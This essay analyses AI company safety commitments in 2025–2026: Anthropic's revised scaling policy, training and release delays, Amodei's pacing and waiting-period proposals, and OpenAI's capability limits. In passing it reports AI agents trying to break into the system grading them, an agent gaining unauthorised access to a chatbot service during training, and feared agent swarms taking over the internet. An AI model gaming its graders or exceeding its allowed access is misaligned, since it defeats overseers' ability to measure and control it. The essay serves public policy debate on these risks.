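In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release for more tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which is based on Bloomberg's reporting. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and the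 company released it. Amodei called the decision to delay painful. The delay cost Anthropic a few days' sales of a finished product, much less than a training pause would cost.

Anthropic also built the protections that its policy required for the next danger level, ASL-3. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and payments to outsiders who find ways around them. The company regards the pressure to finish these safeguards on time as one of the policy's successes. But because Anthropic could meet the ASL-3 condition, this case doesn't show whether a company would keep a promise to stop when it can't meet the condition and its competitors are still working.

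### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third major version, took effect on 24 February. In it, Anthropic says its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. It now argues that the total risk depends on all developers. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

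The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Anthropic pauses training | Anthropic publishes its assessment of the risks and explains whether the benefits justify them |
| If rivals carry on | The pause still applies, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic does not promise to meet the standards it recommends for the industry |
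| How it defines danger | Numbered safety levels, with tests for the next one | Broad thresholds, with the detailed tests left open |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Requirements for going further | Public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |

The difference is clearest at the highest threshold, for AI that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. For now, Anthropic would consider this threshold reached if a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic thinks any developer at that point should be able to argue convincingly that nobody could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a leading state. The developer should also show that no insider, including the chief executive, could get around its controls, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

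Anthropic itself promises to work towards that standard. It will carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development activity, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and publish the findings after at least one independent expert has reviewed them. It could do all this and still be unable to make the argument. The company acknowledges this, writing that it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

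This threshold may be close, since METR thinks AI systems are probably already speeding up Anthropic's research. METR used a later baseline than 2018–2024, so its finding doesn't prove that any model has reached the threshold. But Anthropic gave up the commitment shortly before keeping it might have required large sacrifices.

In public, Anthropic put more emphasis on its rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

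Conditional-scaling researchers object that a one-sided halt could hand the lead to a more dangerous developer. The objection also applies to a one-sided conditional pause, and it is sound if stopping would really have that effect. But Anthropic already had strong competitors in September 2023, when it promised to stop anyway. A promise that lapses when rivals keep going gives little protection in a race, when developers are most tempted to continue.

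The new version does have some advantages. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, so dangerous work is less likely to stay hidden just because the model isn't for sale. The company also says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to reach it. It has kept some commitments to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These commitments would matter a great deal under a verified agreement, but they don't require Anthropic to stop without one.

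Anthropic published three more revisions in April and May. Frequent revision is sensible for rules about a technology that changes this fast, but it also means outsiders cannot rely on any one version still being in force when a dangerous model arrives.

### Delays that no rule required

Later in 2026, the two leading American companies slowed parts of their work anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an otherwise sceptical commentary, reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*.

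OpenAI said it made this decision without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. The news site TechCrunch linked the pause to several security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In one, an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights first, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models,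 and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun confining its most sensitive models to computer clusters that few employees can enter, and was reviewing the tasks and data it trains on. Smaller-scale research continued.

Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November.

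The delays are evidence against the view that a company will never give up anything in a race, but outsiders can't easily check them. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this critic believed that Anthropic had really delayed something. He also noted that it had released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

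The six-week delay will probably do little to postpone danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought the model behind the figure slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is low because research continues during the delay, so algorithmic improvements accumulate for the next training run.

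The six weeks may still do more good than delaying dangerous AI by two or three days if Anthropic uses them to make its weights harder to steal or its next model better behaved. Lifland's figure measures only that delay, so it would be unfair to conclude from it that the six weeks achieved nothing. But it does show that a company can make what it considers a large competitive sacrifice and gain the world almost no extra time.

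In each of these cases, the company's leaders chose to delay some work, and no published threshold triggered the delay automatically. The longest delay on record, four months for Mythos, applied to its release and not to the training of its successor. There is reasonably good evidence that companies will accept short stops of their own choosing, but none yet that a company would stop for years because of its own test results.

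### Pacing, as Amodei first proposed it

Amodei had begun to argue for pacing two months before he announced the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for his change of mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had even tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

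He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He wrote that studying the alignment of that year's models was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can act in the world, deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

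This is nearly the same argument that Rohin Shah made in 2023 for pausing later, when there would be better models to study. By Amodei's account, that time has come. But he still proposes to slow down and not to stop, and says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Banking has a precedent, in supervisors who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.
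- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance, while the United States keeps its controls on chip exports to China.

The evaluators matter most for keeping companies to their promises, because they would prevent a company from quietly dropping a practice it had announced. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once. He also wanted companies to start setting common standards voluntarily, since laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

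*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on the same day to admit evaluators too. Some people inside the companies had already lost patience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned earlier that week, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before that to work on evaluations from outside the company.

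By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but reported that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, because they had trade secrets to protect and found the arrangement costly and inconvenient. Both companies had made this promise voluntarily less than three months earlier, and it did not require them to stop anything.

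### Amodei's proposals for a law

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed that Congress require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had obeyed the rules.

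His two other proposals deal with speed. The first is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei compares it to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor under control. People would have time to study each model before it helped build the next, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

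Anthropic is trying a limited pause. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capabilities research, though it may use it for safety and security work. Anthropic decides which kind of work a project is. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. Rob Bensinger of MIRI expects some alignment research to make models more capable as well.

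Under the last proposal, the authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of ability without matching safety and security measures. This closely resembles the conditional pause that Anthropic dropped as its own promise in February, except that it would bind every frontier developer and a public body would enforce it. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic objected to being the only company to stop. It is harder to know whether the company would support such a power once officials were ready to use it against Claude.

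Lifland prefers a different limit, a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. When a regulator blocks a model as unsafe, the company can dispute that judgement, and the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle who is right. A compute cap doesn't require anyone to agree on how dangerous a particular model is. He still supports giving the government power to block models, because he thinks this is better than trusting companies to judge their own risks.

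People in the industry objected from the opposite side. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei discussed controlling AI at length without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also thought rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition, Freedom Bunker reported.

### How much time a waiting period would buy

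Lifland estimated how long each waiting period would delay two later milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both sets of forecasts are based on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
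|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because each generation of models has to wait before it can help with the next. If research stopped completely during every wait, five generations with a 60-day wait would lose 300 days. But researchers lose much less because they keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day rule delays developers by the equivalent of 2.1 full waits, and a 14-day rule by 2.6.

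Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. At the 60-day rule's ratio of delay to waiting time, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months after every new model. The wait may need to be even longer, since the ratio seems to fall as the wait increases. His proposal lets an agency extend the period substantially, so a law could in principle produce a one-year delay, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would fall far short of that.

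Lifland's figures may also be too generous. He assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. Under Amodei's version, a company might avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that his estimates are very uncertain.

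### OpenAI's proposal

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published its own proposal, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient, beginning with evidence that people can still monitor what its models are doing.

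OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set the thresholds. Perplexity rises and falls with the pretraining loss that Jakub Pachocki had proposed as a basis for a speed limit, so Jared Kaplan's objection to that limit also applies to perplexity. Pachocki accepts that the measure misses some improvements and is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores because the scores come from the company's internal code.

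The proposal resembles a responsible scaling policy (RSP) shared by all the leading companies, which would address Anthropic's objection to stopping alone. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei would give those decisions to public authorities. In an earlier policy paper, OpenAI had called for US-led international safety standards, but said these should not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

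OpenAI ends by saying it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. Taken literally, this is a stronger commitment than Anthropic's 2023 policy, because it could mean never going further. But it is far less specific, because OpenAI does not say what evidence would persuade it that humanity was about to lose control.

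### Why others want more than pacing

Amodei continues to reject a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

That remark is a new unilateral promise, made nine months after the company gave up the old one, and it sets no test. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei did not explain why he thought Anthropic could build AI safely or how he would find out if he was wrong. He also asked whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Only one of Amodei's three reasons depends on rivals continuing, so he may well oppose a pause even then, but he has not said so.

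Halt advocates had objected to this approach before Amodei adopted it. The remark in his essay fits MIRI researcher Nate Soares's 2023 complaint about vague conditions for stopping. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argues that slower development leads to the same outcome, but that holds only if the extra time produces no useful alignment work. Amodei expects a year or two to make a great difference, so he and Miotti disagree mainly about how hard alignment is.

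The AI Futures Project takes a position between them. Lifland wrote that the group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. It thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei's plan for American law could not provide that much time by itself, even if companies fully complied.

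Christiano has also changed his position. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he predicted very rapid progress very soon in a podcast interview in the autumn of 2026, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Halt advocates can fairly point out that the researcher who did most to design RSPs now wants to stop. But he had always expected to support a pause once the evidence of danger was strong enough, so he does not necessarily share MIRI's view that waiting was a mistake.

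### Whether the promises led to binding rules

One reading of this history is that companies drop voluntary promises under competitive pressure. Anthropic was the first major company to make such a promise and had more reason than most to keep it, since its reputation rests on safety. It withdrew the promise before the condition had been met, because of what its rivals might do. If Anthropic would not bind itself to stop alone, a company that cares less about the risk is unlikely to do so.

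The other reading is that the promises were always meant to lead to legislation. Christiano and METR both said in 2023 that voluntary policies were not enough. Company frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Supporters of this reading can also cite Amodei's call for a legal power to block training, which would have been harder to imagine if companies had not spent three years writing down thresholds and safeguards.

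Amodei calls the spread of voluntary safety steps between companies a "race to the top". When new employees choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. Altman's quick agreement to admit evaluators fits this account. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade if even the best practices are far from adequate, as he believes they are.

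The two readings are compatible, because competition can lead a company to abandon a promise that has already given legislators something to copy. So far, though, legislators have mostly copied the easier part. In November 2026, Amodei was still asking Congress for the power to stop a training run, the part of the 2023 policy that mattered most for the frontier as a whole. Anthropic also writes separate documents to comply with laws such as SB 53, so a legal requirement to publish a framework does not by itself turn the company's own policy into law.

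Timing is the main problem for Christiano's original argument. He expected responsible scaling policies to restrain companies while governments developed rules. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause before Congress had created a replacement, and by Christiano's own recent forecast, there may be less than a year left to create one.
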